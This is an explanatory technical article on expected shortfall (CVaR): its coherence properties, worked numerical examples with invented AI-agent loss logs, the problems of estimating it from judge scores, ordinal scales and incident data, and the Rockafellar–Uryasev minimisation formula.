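# Expected shortfall for rare AI failures: what the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula can and cannot estimate in deployment

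## Expected shortfall and what makes a risk measure coherent

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1% or 5%. Much of the literature calls it conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. ES is a risk measure, a rule that turns a whole distribution of possible losses into a single number. It comes from finance, where it displaced an older measure called value-at-risk (VaR), which is a quantile of the loss. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, used VaR for market risk before switching to ES, a change that Majumdar and Pavone (2017) date to 2014 in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) notes that ES is now the official measure behind banks' minimum capital.

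People who evaluate AI systems have begun to use expected shortfall (ES). *SHARP* (2026), a method for scoring the social harms of language models, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety metric. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies ES to fleets of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The mean and the worst case are both poor measures of risk here. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. A car designed only to avoid the worst case, a crash, would stay parked. ES lies between the two, and how close it is to each depends on how much of the tail it averages over.

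ES is tractable for a deployed AI system in the sense that it is easy to compute from a list of losses. It is much harder to estimate the true value accurately from the losses recorded in deployment.

### Loss, level and tail

Let the loss L measure the harm from one unit of use, such as a task or a session, with higher values meaning more harm. Let the level β be the share of cases outside the tail, so when β = 0.99, the tail is the worst 1% of cases. Value at risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest value x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β. Expected shortfall (ES) at level β is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of cases.

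Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 1% of cases, while ES is the expected loss in those cases. They understandably find it strange that risk managers so often asked for VaR.

In an invented log of 1,000 tasks from an AI agent, 980 tasks lose nothing, 15 lose $100 each, four lose $1,000 each and one loses $50,000. The losses total $55,500, so the mean is $55.50 a task. At β = 0.99, the tail is the ten worst tasks. VaR is $100, because 98% of tasks lose nothing and 99.5% lose $100 or less, so $100 is the smallest loss that covers at least 99% of tasks. ES is the mean of the ten worst losses, which are one of $50,000, four of $1,000 and five of $100. They total $54,500, so ES is $5,450.

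If the worst task had cost $5 million, VaR would still be $100, but ES would rise to $500,450. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) consider it a very serious shortcoming of VaR that it does not reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold.

The level matters a good deal, as the same log shows:

| Level β | Tasks in the tail | VaR | ES |
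|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | $0 | $555 |
| 0.95 | 50 | $0 | $1,110 |
| 0.98 | 20 | $0 | $2,775 |
| 0.99 | 10 | $100 | $5,450 |
| 0.995 | 5 | $100 | $10,800 |
| 0.999 | 1 | $1,000 | $50,000 |

VaR moves in jumps. It is zero at β = 0.98 and $100 at any level just above. ES has no jumps, because it is also the average of VaR over all the levels from β up to 1:

ES_β(L) = (1 / (1 − β)) · ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from β to 1.

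In the log, VaR is $100 for levels between 0.99 and 0.995, $1,000 between 0.995 and 0.999, and $50,000 above 0.999. Averaging these values, weighted by the widths of their intervals, gives $5,450 again. The same number is also the minimum of a simple function of one auxiliary variable. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this formula in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) for choosing portfolios.

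### When many losses tie

At β = 0.99 the tail consists of the worst ten tasks. Only five of the fifteen tasks that lost $100 fit in it, and the choice of which five is arbitrary because their losses are equal. Ties like this will often occur in AI losses, since most tasks lose exactly zero and the rest tend to cluster at a few values.

Many texts define ES as the average of all losses at or above VaR. In the log that rule takes in twenty tasks and gives $2,775, about half the right answer. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR takes in five tasks and gives $10,800. Neither figure is the average of the worst 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper gives the correct blend:

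ES = λ · VaR + (1 − λ) · E[L | L > VaR], where λ = (P(L ≤ VaR) − β) / (1 − β).

Here λ = (0.995 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0.5, so ES is half of $100 plus half of $10,800, which is $5,450. If no loss exceeds VaR, ES equals VaR. The weight λ is the fraction of the tail made up of losses equal to VaR. The tail can also include only part of a single observation. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, work through an example with six equally likely losses at β = 7/12. The tail then holds two and a half losses, so the two largest get a weight of 2/5 each and the third largest gets 1/5.

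The three versions agree when the loss has a continuous distribution. *SHARP* uses the "at or above VaR" version and describes it as coherent, which is true for continuous scores. On a finite set of prompts, its figure is close to ES only when few prompts tie at the threshold.

### The four axioms

A risk measure is coherent if it has the four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out as those a sensible measure ought to have. Majumdar and Pavone interpret these properties for robots by imagining a certification agency that requires a deposit before a robot may operate. The risk ρ(L) is the size of the deposit, which must be large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the robot's costs. This interpretation applies equally well to a software agent.

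*Monotonicity* requires that if L ≤ L′ in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′). An agent that never does more harm than another, on any task, must not need a larger deposit. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that a common rule of thumb, the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, violates this requirement. Suppose one agent loses $100 on every task, and another loses $100 on half of them and nothing on the rest. The second agent never loses more than the first, but under "mean plus two standard deviations" it scores 150 and the first scores 100.

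*Translation invariance* requires that ρ(L + m) = ρ(L) + m for a fixed amount m. If a company adds a human check that costs $2 on every task, the deposit goes up by $2. In the log, ES would rise from $5,450 to $5,452.

*Positive homogeneity* requires that ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any k ≥ 0. The risk in cents, for example, is a hundred times the risk in dollars. For AI, the axiom also requires the loss to be a quantity that can sensibly be multiplied, and a severity grade from 1 to 5 does not obviously qualify. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money before they state any of the axioms. The axiom does not imply that two agents carry twice the risk of one, because doubling every loss of a single agent is different from adding a second agent, whose failures may fall on other tasks.

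*Subadditivity* covers that second case: ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′). The risk of two combined losses is at most the sum of their separate risks. Acerbi and Tasche illustrate its use with a bank that has several branches. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the regulator wants to be sure that the whole bank holds enough. An operator that sets aside a reserve for each of its AI agents wants the same assurance about the fleet.

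ES has all four properties. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved this for every loss distribution with a finite tail average, with or without ties. Three of the axioms are easy to check. For the fourth, subadditivity, their 2001 paper gives a simple argument. If agents A and B run side by side for 1,000 days, the pair's ES is their average combined loss over the ten days when that loss is greatest. A's losses on those days cannot total more than its losses on its own ten worst days, and the same is true of B. Adding the two totals and dividing by ten shows that the pair's ES is no larger than the sum of their separate ES values. The argument requires averaging exactly ten days each time, so it fails for the "at or above VaR" shortcut because ties change how many days go into the average.

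### Two agents

VaR is not subadditive, as an example with two independent agents shows. Each agent loses 1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At β = 0.95, each has a VaR of 0 because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. Both avoid a loss in only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of cases, which is less than 95%, so the VaR of their combined loss is 1, more than the sum of their separate VaRs.

All of an agent's failures fall within its worst 5% of cases and make up four-fifths of them, so its ES is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Both agents fail with probability 0.0016, for a loss of 2, and in the remaining 0.0484 of the pair's tail only one fails, for a loss of 1. The pair's ES is therefore (0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.032, well below the 1.6 that two separate reserves would supply. The shortcut has the same problem as VaR: it gives only 0.04 for each agent, because with a VaR of 0 it averages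 over all cases, but about 1.02 for the pair.

Independence is a generous assumption for AI agents. Keep each agent's failure rate at 0.04 and change only how the failures coincide:

| How the two agents fail | VaR of the pair | ES of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never at the same time | 1 | 1 |
| Independently | 1 | 1.032 |
| Always at the same time | 0 | 1.6 |

The top row has the same structure as the counterexample in Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper, which uses two risky bonds that never default together instead of two agents. The bottom row is the worrying case for AI because VaR falls to zero when one fault brings down both agents. ES rises to the sum of the agents' separate values, so it doesn't show a diversification benefit where none exists.

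Agents that run on the same underlying model fall somewhere near that bottom row. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* compares the shared model to the common factor in models of loan portfolios, a source of risk that does not average away as the portfolio grows. A hundred copies of one agent may therefore diversify risk far less than a hundred unrelated agents would.

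Subadditivity is also the axiom that critics dispute. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, objects that bank mergers can create extra risk, and *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) argues that a subadditive rule for capital can leave a merged firm with a greater risk of shortfall than before. The axiom concerns the plain sum of two losses, L + L′. If two AI agents read each other's messages, they may fail in ways that neither would alone, and their combined loss is then no longer L + L′. So adding up the ES values of separately tested agents gives an upper bound for the fleet only if running them together leaves each agent's losses unchanged, which has to be tested empirically because coherence doesn't guarantee it.

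### Coherence and estimation

The coherence axioms concern a risk measure applied to a known loss distribution. They place no condition on how much data it takes to learn that distribution or on how far an estimate may be from the true value, so a coherent measure can still produce unreliable estimates.

Some coherent risk measures are plainly unhelpful. Sarykalin and colleagues list the mean and the maximum loss as coherent. Acerbi and Simonetti (2002), in *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk*, call the worst case a perfectly legitimate coherent measure, and add that it is infinite whenever losses have no upper bound. ES can also be infinite if the tail is heavy enough. The worst thing in last month's log would be a poor estimate of the worst thing an AI agent could ever do.

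However, VaR tends to be easier to estimate reliably than ES. Sarykalin and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of the minimisation formula, say that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that ES is useful for describing the extreme tail only if the extreme losses are estimated correctly. VaR depends on one point of the distribution, whereas ES depends on the whole tail beyond it, which, according to *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026), has a profound effect on the quality of the estimates. If the $50,000 task in the log of 1,000 tasks had happened to go well and cost nothing, VaR would still be $100, but ES would be $460 instead of $5,450, even though the agent and its true risk would be the same.

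Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives its best average score only to the true value, as squared error does for the mean. This property makes forecasts easier to compare. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) explains that ES is coherent but not elicitable on its own, while VaR is elicitable even though it is not coherent. Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, but choosing ES for its coherence still makes forecasts harder to compare.

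### Pass/fail losses and rare losses

Two further limits come from the definition itself and would remain with unlimited data.

Many AI evaluations record only whether the system failed. Let L be 1 for a failure, with probability p, and 0 otherwise. If p is smaller than 1 − β, every failure fits into the tail, zeros fill the rest, and the average is p / (1 − β). If p is larger, the tail contains nothing but failures and the average is 1. Hence

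ES = min(1, p / (1 − β)).

This is the failure rate, rescaled and capped at 1. At β = 0.99, a system that fails on 0.2% of tasks has an ES of 0.2, while systems that fail on 1% and on 30% both have an ES of 1. ES therefore contains no more information than the failure rate, and at the cap it contains less, because different failure rates give the same value. An average over the tail is useful only when some failures are worse than others.

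The same thing happens with graded losses if they are rare enough. Suppose losses are never negative and the chance of any loss at all is at most 1 − β. The tail then contains every loss there is, plus some zeros, and

ES = E[L] / (1 − β).

The first three rows of the table of levels follow this rule, since $55.50 divided by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 gives $555, $1,110 and $2,775. In this range, ES at a given level is a fixed multiple of the mean, so both measures rank systems in the same order.

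That is a drawback, because rare and severe losses are the usual reason for using ES. For example, an agent that loses $100 on one task in a hundred and an agent that loses $1 million on one task in a million both have a mean loss of $1. At β = 0.99, both also have a VaR of 0 and an ES of $100, so these figures don't distinguish small, fairly frequent losses from a rare disaster. At β = 0.999, the first agent's ES is still $100 and the second's is $1,000. The second agent's ES reaches $1 million only when the tail shrinks to one task in a million, and a log of 1,000 tasks would most likely contain no such loss.

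## Turning AI failures into losses that can be averaged

Expected shortfall averages numbers, but an AI system's log mostly holds text and tool calls. To compute it, someone first has to decide which entries are failures, which failures hurt anybody, and how badly.

Even identifying a failure takes judgment. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) repeatedly asked a language model to classify a borrower whose correct category was medium risk. Under one wording of the prompt, some answers began with "high risk" and then changed to "medium risk". Those answers are errors if only the first classification counts, but if the whole answer counts, the model was right every time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino compute an expected loss only where they can assign a meaningful loss to each response.

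### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, keeps the three decisions apart. For one type of failure and one unit of use, such as a session,

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity given harm.

Harm here means harm that remains after the safeguards have acted. If an agent tries to issue too large a refund and a server blocks it, the failure causes no harm. Severity has to be a quantity for which twice the number means twice the harm, such as dollars, hours of outage or people affected. The equation is true by definition, but each factor needs its own evidence. Failure rates come from realistic use, harm rates from tests that force failures, and severity from evidence about consequences. Srivastava separately treats misuse and harm from a system that works as intended.

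An invented example from *R-BED* compares three versions of one agent:

| Version | P(failure) | P(harm given failure) | Expected severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent check | 0.04 | 0.80 | 60 | 1.92 |
| Independent limit check | 0.04 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.028 |
| Limit check and reduced authority | 0.03 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.009 |

The check does nothing to the failure rate. Average severity goes up because the harms that still get through are the larger ones.

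The equation gives the mean loss, while ES also depends on how severity varies. Without the check, 3.2% of sessions end in harm. At β = 0.99, the tail contains only about the worst third of these harms, so ES is at least 60. With the check, 0.04% of sessions end in harm, all of them fit in the tail, and ES is 0.028 / 0.01 = 2.8. At β = 0.9999, however, ES with the check is at least 70. Average severity isn't enough to determine whether the check has lowered ES at that level, because that depends on whether the check stops the very largest losses.

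Srivastava defines ES using the shortcut of averaging the losses at or above VaR. With the check in place, this gives the plain mean of 0.028 at β = 0.99, which is one hundredth of the correct value.

*R-BED* permits a tail measure only where "a defensible loss distribution exists". Otherwise the evaluator reports stress scenarios. Each describes a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a component that many agents share, and is used to assess whether the organisation could withstand it. The evaluator does not need to estimate the event's probability. Restricting tail measures in this way seems sensible, although what counts as defensible is a matter of judgment. Srivastava also states that the framework has no empirical validation.

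### A tail average of judge scores

Most evaluations of language models have no dollar losses, so they use harm scores that a judge (a person or a model) gives each output. *SHARP* is the fullest attempt so far to take a tail average of such scores. Three language models rate every answer on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether its claims are sound). *SHARP* converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines the three judges' scores with a formula that gives extra weight to the harshest. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 combine to about 0.6, compared with a mean of 0.4.

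This leaves four scores per answer, h₁ to h₄. They combine into one harm score,

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄),

and the loss is the cumulative log-risk, L = −log(1 − H). ES at β = 0.95 is the average of L over the worst 5% of 901 prompts, or about 45 prompts. The study covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including these six:

| Model | Mean of L | ES of L (95% interval) | ES of H |
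|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 0.965 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 0.984 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 0.998 |

ES separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models at the 95% level. However, the results in *SHARP* only weakly support its claim that averages hide large differences in the tail. On these prompts, ranking the eleven models by ES instead of the mean only swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap. Models whose means are within 10% of each other differ in ES by at most about 13%.

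### What logarithms do to severity

The function −log(1 − H) turns 0.9 into 2.3, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, so L spreads out models whose H scores are all close to 1.

Taking logarithms also changes what the average means. Exponentiating an average of logarithms gives a geometric mean. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the geometric mean of 1 − H over its worst prompts is e^(−1.69), or about 0.18. Llama's ES is five times as large, but that does not make its worst answers five times as harmful. *SHARP* describes H and L as meaningful for ordering, not as calibrated probabilities of harm.

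The logarithm is infinite when H reaches 1, so *SHARP* adds a millionth inside it. A score of exactly 1 on one dimension then contributes 13.8 to L. If the constant were a billionth, the same score would contribute 20.7. That change would raise ES by about 0.15 for each such prompt in the tail, even though the harm would be the same.

Taking logarithms of money has the opposite effect, because it squeezes large losses together. In the invented log of 1,000 agent tasks, the ten worst losses average $5,450. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives $468. If the worst loss were $5 million instead of $50,000, ES would rise to $500,450, but the logarithmic version would rise only to $741. Taking logarithms first is therefore a poor choice if ES is meant to reveal losses that large.

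### Scores with a ceiling and scales without distances

A score capped at 1 cannot distinguish a catastrophe from a lesser failure that also scores 1. Ten of the eleven models in *SHARP* have an ES of H above 0.96, and the logarithm cannot distinguish two answers that both received the top score. Written severity scales are also capped. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which examines the safety of advice to individual users, uses a seven-level scale whose highest level covers death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin. One person's financial ruin and a thousand deaths could both score 7, and ES on this scale can never exceed 7.

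The steps below the ceiling cause a different problem because such scales are ordinal, ranking harms without fixing the distances between them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Substantial" financial harm meant $1 million to $100 million, "severe" meant $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" meant more than $100 billion.

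Suppose we rate substantial, severe and catastrophic incidents 3, 4 and 5, and compare two systems by the average rating of their ten worst incidents. The first system's ten incidents are all severe, so its average is 4. The second system has six substantial and four catastrophic incidents, so its average is 3.8. The second looks safer, but its average loss is more than $40 billion, while the first system's is at most $10 billion. More data would not fix this. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises the same objection to leaderboards that average ordinal scores.

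Two risks can have the same average severity rating but different chances of catastrophic harm. The experts gave dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the same mean severity, 3.49, but put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the same step on the scale may not represent equal severity for different kinds of harm. For instance, an authoritarian lock-in might be as severe as 100 million deaths, rather than the one million that marks the top step.

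*SHARP* has the same problem. It converts ratings from 1 to 10 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, which assumes that all the steps are equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* discusses a fix, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the gaps between steps together with the strictness of each judge. This makes comparisons fairer but still does not produce a loss in dollars or lives. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of harm using only the order of severities, not the distances between them.

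Ordinal scales are still useful. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades tool-using agents by the worst action they took, which revealed that a defence with zero reported successful attacks had still let a harmful action through. For harms graded on an ordinal scale, Srivastava recommends reporting the probability of reaching at least a given level. This is less convenient than a single tail average, but it doesn't require making up numerical distances between levels.

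### Judges who disagree with people

Language-model judges are better at ranking cases than at scoring them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI responses. Every set-up ordered pairs of responses better than chance, with a median accuracy of 63%, but every set-up was also biased in the level of its scores. In *FUSE*, a test of dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their judge broadly matched three experts' ordering of harm but scored 18.4 points higher than they did on a 100-point scale. They therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

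Judges' bias varies between tasks, so ES can't be corrected by simply subtracting 18.4 points, as it could if every score were too high by that amount. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), language models flagged hateful comments more readily than the median person did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians, and adding judges did not bring the scores closer to the clinicians'. Correcting a judge therefore requires human ratings from the same task, including its worst cases.

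*Chain of Risk* (2026), however, found that judges agreed with people about unsafe reasoning at least as well as people agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.71 between judges and people and 0.62 between people. But the sample was a balanced set of 80 examples, and deployment is far from balanced. When nearly every case is safe, two judges can agree most of the time by calling everything safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports one judge that matched the others on 85% of safety ratings but had a kappa of only 0.02.

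When harms are rare, even a small rate of false flags can greatly inflate ES. Suppose one session in 10,000 does real harm, each harmful session counts as a loss of 1, and a judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At β = 0.99, the true ES is 0.01, but the ES computed from the judge's flags is 1. Out of a million sessions, the tail would contain 10,000, of which only about 100 did harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly compares detecting mental health emergencies to testing for a rare disease. Human review does not fully solve this, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

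*SHARP* has no human calibration. Its ranking of models barely changes when any one judge is removed, but the judges agree less about which prompts are worst, and those prompts make up the tail.

### Harms that surface late or never

A task's logged loss may be zero because nothing went wrong or because nobody has complained yet. If the $50,000 loss in the log of 1,000 tasks was discovered three months later, the estimated ES would be $460 until then and $5,450 afterwards.

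Public records have long delays of this kind. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter an incident database, and that even the EU AI Act allows 2 to 15 days for serious incidents. The number of people harmed may take longer still to establish, so *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests leaving it to follow-up reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a correction from epidemiology. It estimates the usual delay from past reports and scales up recent counts to allow for incidents not yet reported, but it cannot account for harms that are never reported.

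Many harms are never reported as incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce a single event to report. Even when incidents are reported, their costs are often missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. When a company had not disclosed an incident, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left the cost out.

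Incident databases also don't record the number of uses in which nothing happened, which is needed to find the worst 1% of uses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. An operator's own logs include the uneventful uses, so they are a better starting point for ES, even if news reports reveal harms that the logs miss.

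### Message, session, user or day

The worst 1% of messages can give a different expected shortfall (ES) from the worst 1% of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress in users, not model failures, but the same arithmetic applies to failures. If each affected user or message counted as a loss of 1, ES at β = 0.999 (the average loss over the worst 0.1%) would be 0.7 for users and 0.1 for messages.

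Clustering makes the choice matter more. Imagine 10,000 messages in 1,000 sessions of ten messages each. They come from 100 users over 100 days, with ten sessions per user and ten per day. Twenty messages do $100 of harm each, so the total is always $2,000. Only the way the harmful messages cluster changes:

| Where the 20 harmful messages fall | ES per message | ES per session | ES per user | ES per day |
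|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sessions, all with different users on different days | $20 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Two sessions with one user, on two days | $20 | $200 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten sessions with ten users, on one day | $20 | $200 | $200 | $2,000 |

All figures are for β = 0.99. ES per message is the same in every row because the harmful messages are only 0.2% of the total and all fit in the 1% tail. It therefore does not show whether one user suffered twenty harms or something broke for everyone on the same day. Because ES is subadditive and each user sends 100 messages, clustering can raise ES per user to at most 100 times ES per message. The second row reaches that limit.

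The right unit depends on who bears the loss. A company that holds a daily reserve needs ES per day, while one worried about vulnerable people needs ES per user. Srivastava requires every rate or loss to name its unit and denominator, and a published ES without them is nearly meaningless. Larger units leave fewer observations in the tail. The same 10,000 messages put 100 observations there when the unit is a message, but only one when it is a day.

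## The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, step by step

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula finds expected shortfall (ES) by minimising a function of one number, the threshold c. For a loss L and a level β, the function is

F(c) = c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β).

The term max(L − c, 0) is the excess of a loss over c, and it is zero for any loss of c or less. The formula is then

ES = min F(c), taken over all values of c.

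Value-at-risk (VaR) is a value of c at which F reaches this minimum.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published the formula in 2000 for continuous loss distributions, which have no ties. According to Sarykalin and colleagues, Pflug then defined the risk measure as the minimum in the formula. In 2002 Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the formula for any loss distribution with a finite mean, so it applies to logs where most losses are zero. Acerbi and Simonetti credit the method to Pflug, Rockafellar and Uryasev. *A note on conditional value at risk (CVaR)* (Howlett and Piantadosi, 2007) gives a direct proof of the general version.

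### Why the minimum is the tail average

For a single loss, the excess max(L − c, 0) falls in a straight line as c rises, then stays at zero once c passes L. That shape is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. Averaging convex functions gives another convex function, and so does adding c. F is therefore convex, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum.

To find the slope of F, raise c by a small amount d. The first term goes up by d. The excess goes down by d for each loss above c, and those losses make up a share P(L > c) of all cases. Hence

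slope of F at c = 1 − P(L > c) / (1 − β).

Raising c lowers F while more than a share 1 − β of losses exceed c, and increases F once fewer do. The slope is zero where exactly a share 1 − β of losses exceed c, which is at the VaR. There, E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β) is the average excess over VaR within the tail, so adding VaR gives the average loss within the tail, which is ES.

In the invented log of 1,000 agent tasks, 980 lost nothing, 15 lost $100, four lost $1,000 and one lost $50,000. At β = 0.99 the tail is ten tasks, so F(c) is c plus a tenth of the total excess:

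| c | Total excess over c | F(c) | Slope just above c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $55,500 | $5,550 | −1 |
| $100 | $53,500 | $5,450 | 0.5 |
| $1,000 | $49,000 | $5,900 | 0.9 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | 1 |

The minimum is $5,450 at c = $100, matching the average of the ten worst losses.

The slope jumps from −1 to 0.5 at $100 without being zero, because 2% of tasks lost $100 or more and only 0.5% lost more than $100. The 2002 proof handles such jumps by taking the slope separately on each side of c. The minimum is where the left slope is zero or negative and the right slope is zero or positive. We don't need to decide which five of the fifteen tied tasks belong in the tail, since all fifteen have zero excess over $100.

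At β = 0.98 the slope is zero from $0 to $100, so every c in that range gives the same minimum, $2,775. VaR is the lower end of the range, $0. When β rises just above 0.98, the best c becomes $100 but the minimum barely changes, so VaR jumps and ES doesn't.

### What became easier

Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that their formula gives ES without calculating VaR separately, and that it produces VaR as a by-product. This is convenient, but the formula is more useful for choosing a system's settings to make ES small.

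Sorting makes that choice difficult. Acerbi and Simonetti explain that a smooth change in the settings can abruptly reorder the cases, and ordinary minimisation methods then fail. But ES only requires separating the tail from the other cases, and a single threshold is enough to do that.

Suppose an operator divides each day's work between agents A and B, and each agent's loss is proportional to its share of the work. With all the work, A would have lost 12 on the first of four days, and B would have lost 6 on the second. Neither would have lost anything else. At β = 0.75 the tail is the single worst day. If A gets a share w, ES is the larger of 12w and 6(1 − w), which is 12 if A does everything and 6 if B does. It is lowest at w = 1/3, where it is 4. That is also the point at which the worst day changes from the second to the first. The formula reaches the same answer, with no ranking of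 days, by minimising

c + max(12w − c, 0) + max(6(1 − w) − c, 0)

over w and c ≥ 0 together.

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that this joint minimisation gives the same result as minimising ES directly over the settings. If each loss is convex in the settings, the joint problem is convex too. If each loss is linear in them, as here, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The linear program has a variable uᵢ for each case i, with the constraints uᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ ≥ Lᵢ − c, and minimises c + Σuᵢ / (n(1 − β)), where n is the number of cases. At the minimum, each uᵢ equals the excess for its case.

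In Rockafellar and Uryasev's tests from the year 2000, choosing among three assets with 20,000 simulated outcomes took under two minutes on a 300 MHz desktop computer. In a second example, they adjusted the positions in a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. The best change to one position cut ES by 82%, and adjusting four positions together cut it by 98%.

F is an average over cases, so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it for larger problems. This method adjusts the settings after each case or small batch of cases. At β = 0.99, a case with a loss above c pushes c up by 99 small steps, and any other case pushes it down by one step. The pushes balance when 1% of losses lie above c. Cetingoz, Fermanian and Guéant (2022), in *Risk Budgeting Portfolios*, use the formula to build portfolios this way without computing ES separately. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) minimises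 over a threshold and a predictive model together, to train models on data that may not represent the population. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) replaces the kink in max(L − c, 0) with a smooth curve to help the solver, and sharpens the curve as fitting proceeds.

Rare tails still make the optimisation slow. At β = 0.99, about 99 cases in 100 have no effect on the system's settings, because their losses are below c. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) compares upper limits on the computation two methods need when losses are bounded and convex. If c is optimised along with the settings, the limit grows with the square of 1/(1 − β). The paper's own method instead finds the tail afresh within each small batch, and its limit grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − β). Moving from the worst 10% to the worst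 1% multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by 10.

These methods are harder to apply to AI agents than to the portfolios in the examples. Losses are rarely convex in a prompt, an approval rule or the weights of a neural network, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. The solver also needs the loss that each case would have produced under every setting it tries. In finance that is simple arithmetic, but an agent's log records losses only under the settings in use at the time, so the operator would have to re-run the tasks or simulate them. Rockafellar and Uryasev also assume that the decision does not affect the outside world's behaviour, but users may well behave differently when the agent changes.

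### What stayed the same

For a fixed log, sorting the losses and averaging the worst 1% gives the same number as the formula. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper also includes the sorted version. A laptop can easily sort a million session losses, so anyone who just wants the ES of last month's log gains almost nothing from the minimisation.

The formula also adds no information about the tail, and most of the log's ES still comes from the single $50,000 task. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) presents the formula and warns that any calculation of a mean depends on the tails of the distribution in ways that are hard to control.

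### Any fixed threshold gives an upper bound

Since ES is the minimum of F, F(c) ≥ ES for every c. An operator can use this to show that ES is within a limit without finding VaR. If the 1,000 tasks were the whole loss distribution and the limit were $6,000, c = $1,000 would show this, because F($1,000) = $5,900. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this property to impose limits at several levels at once while optimising something else, such as cost.

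When losses are never negative, setting c = 0 gives a bound that needs only the mean:

ES ≤ E[L] / (1 − β).

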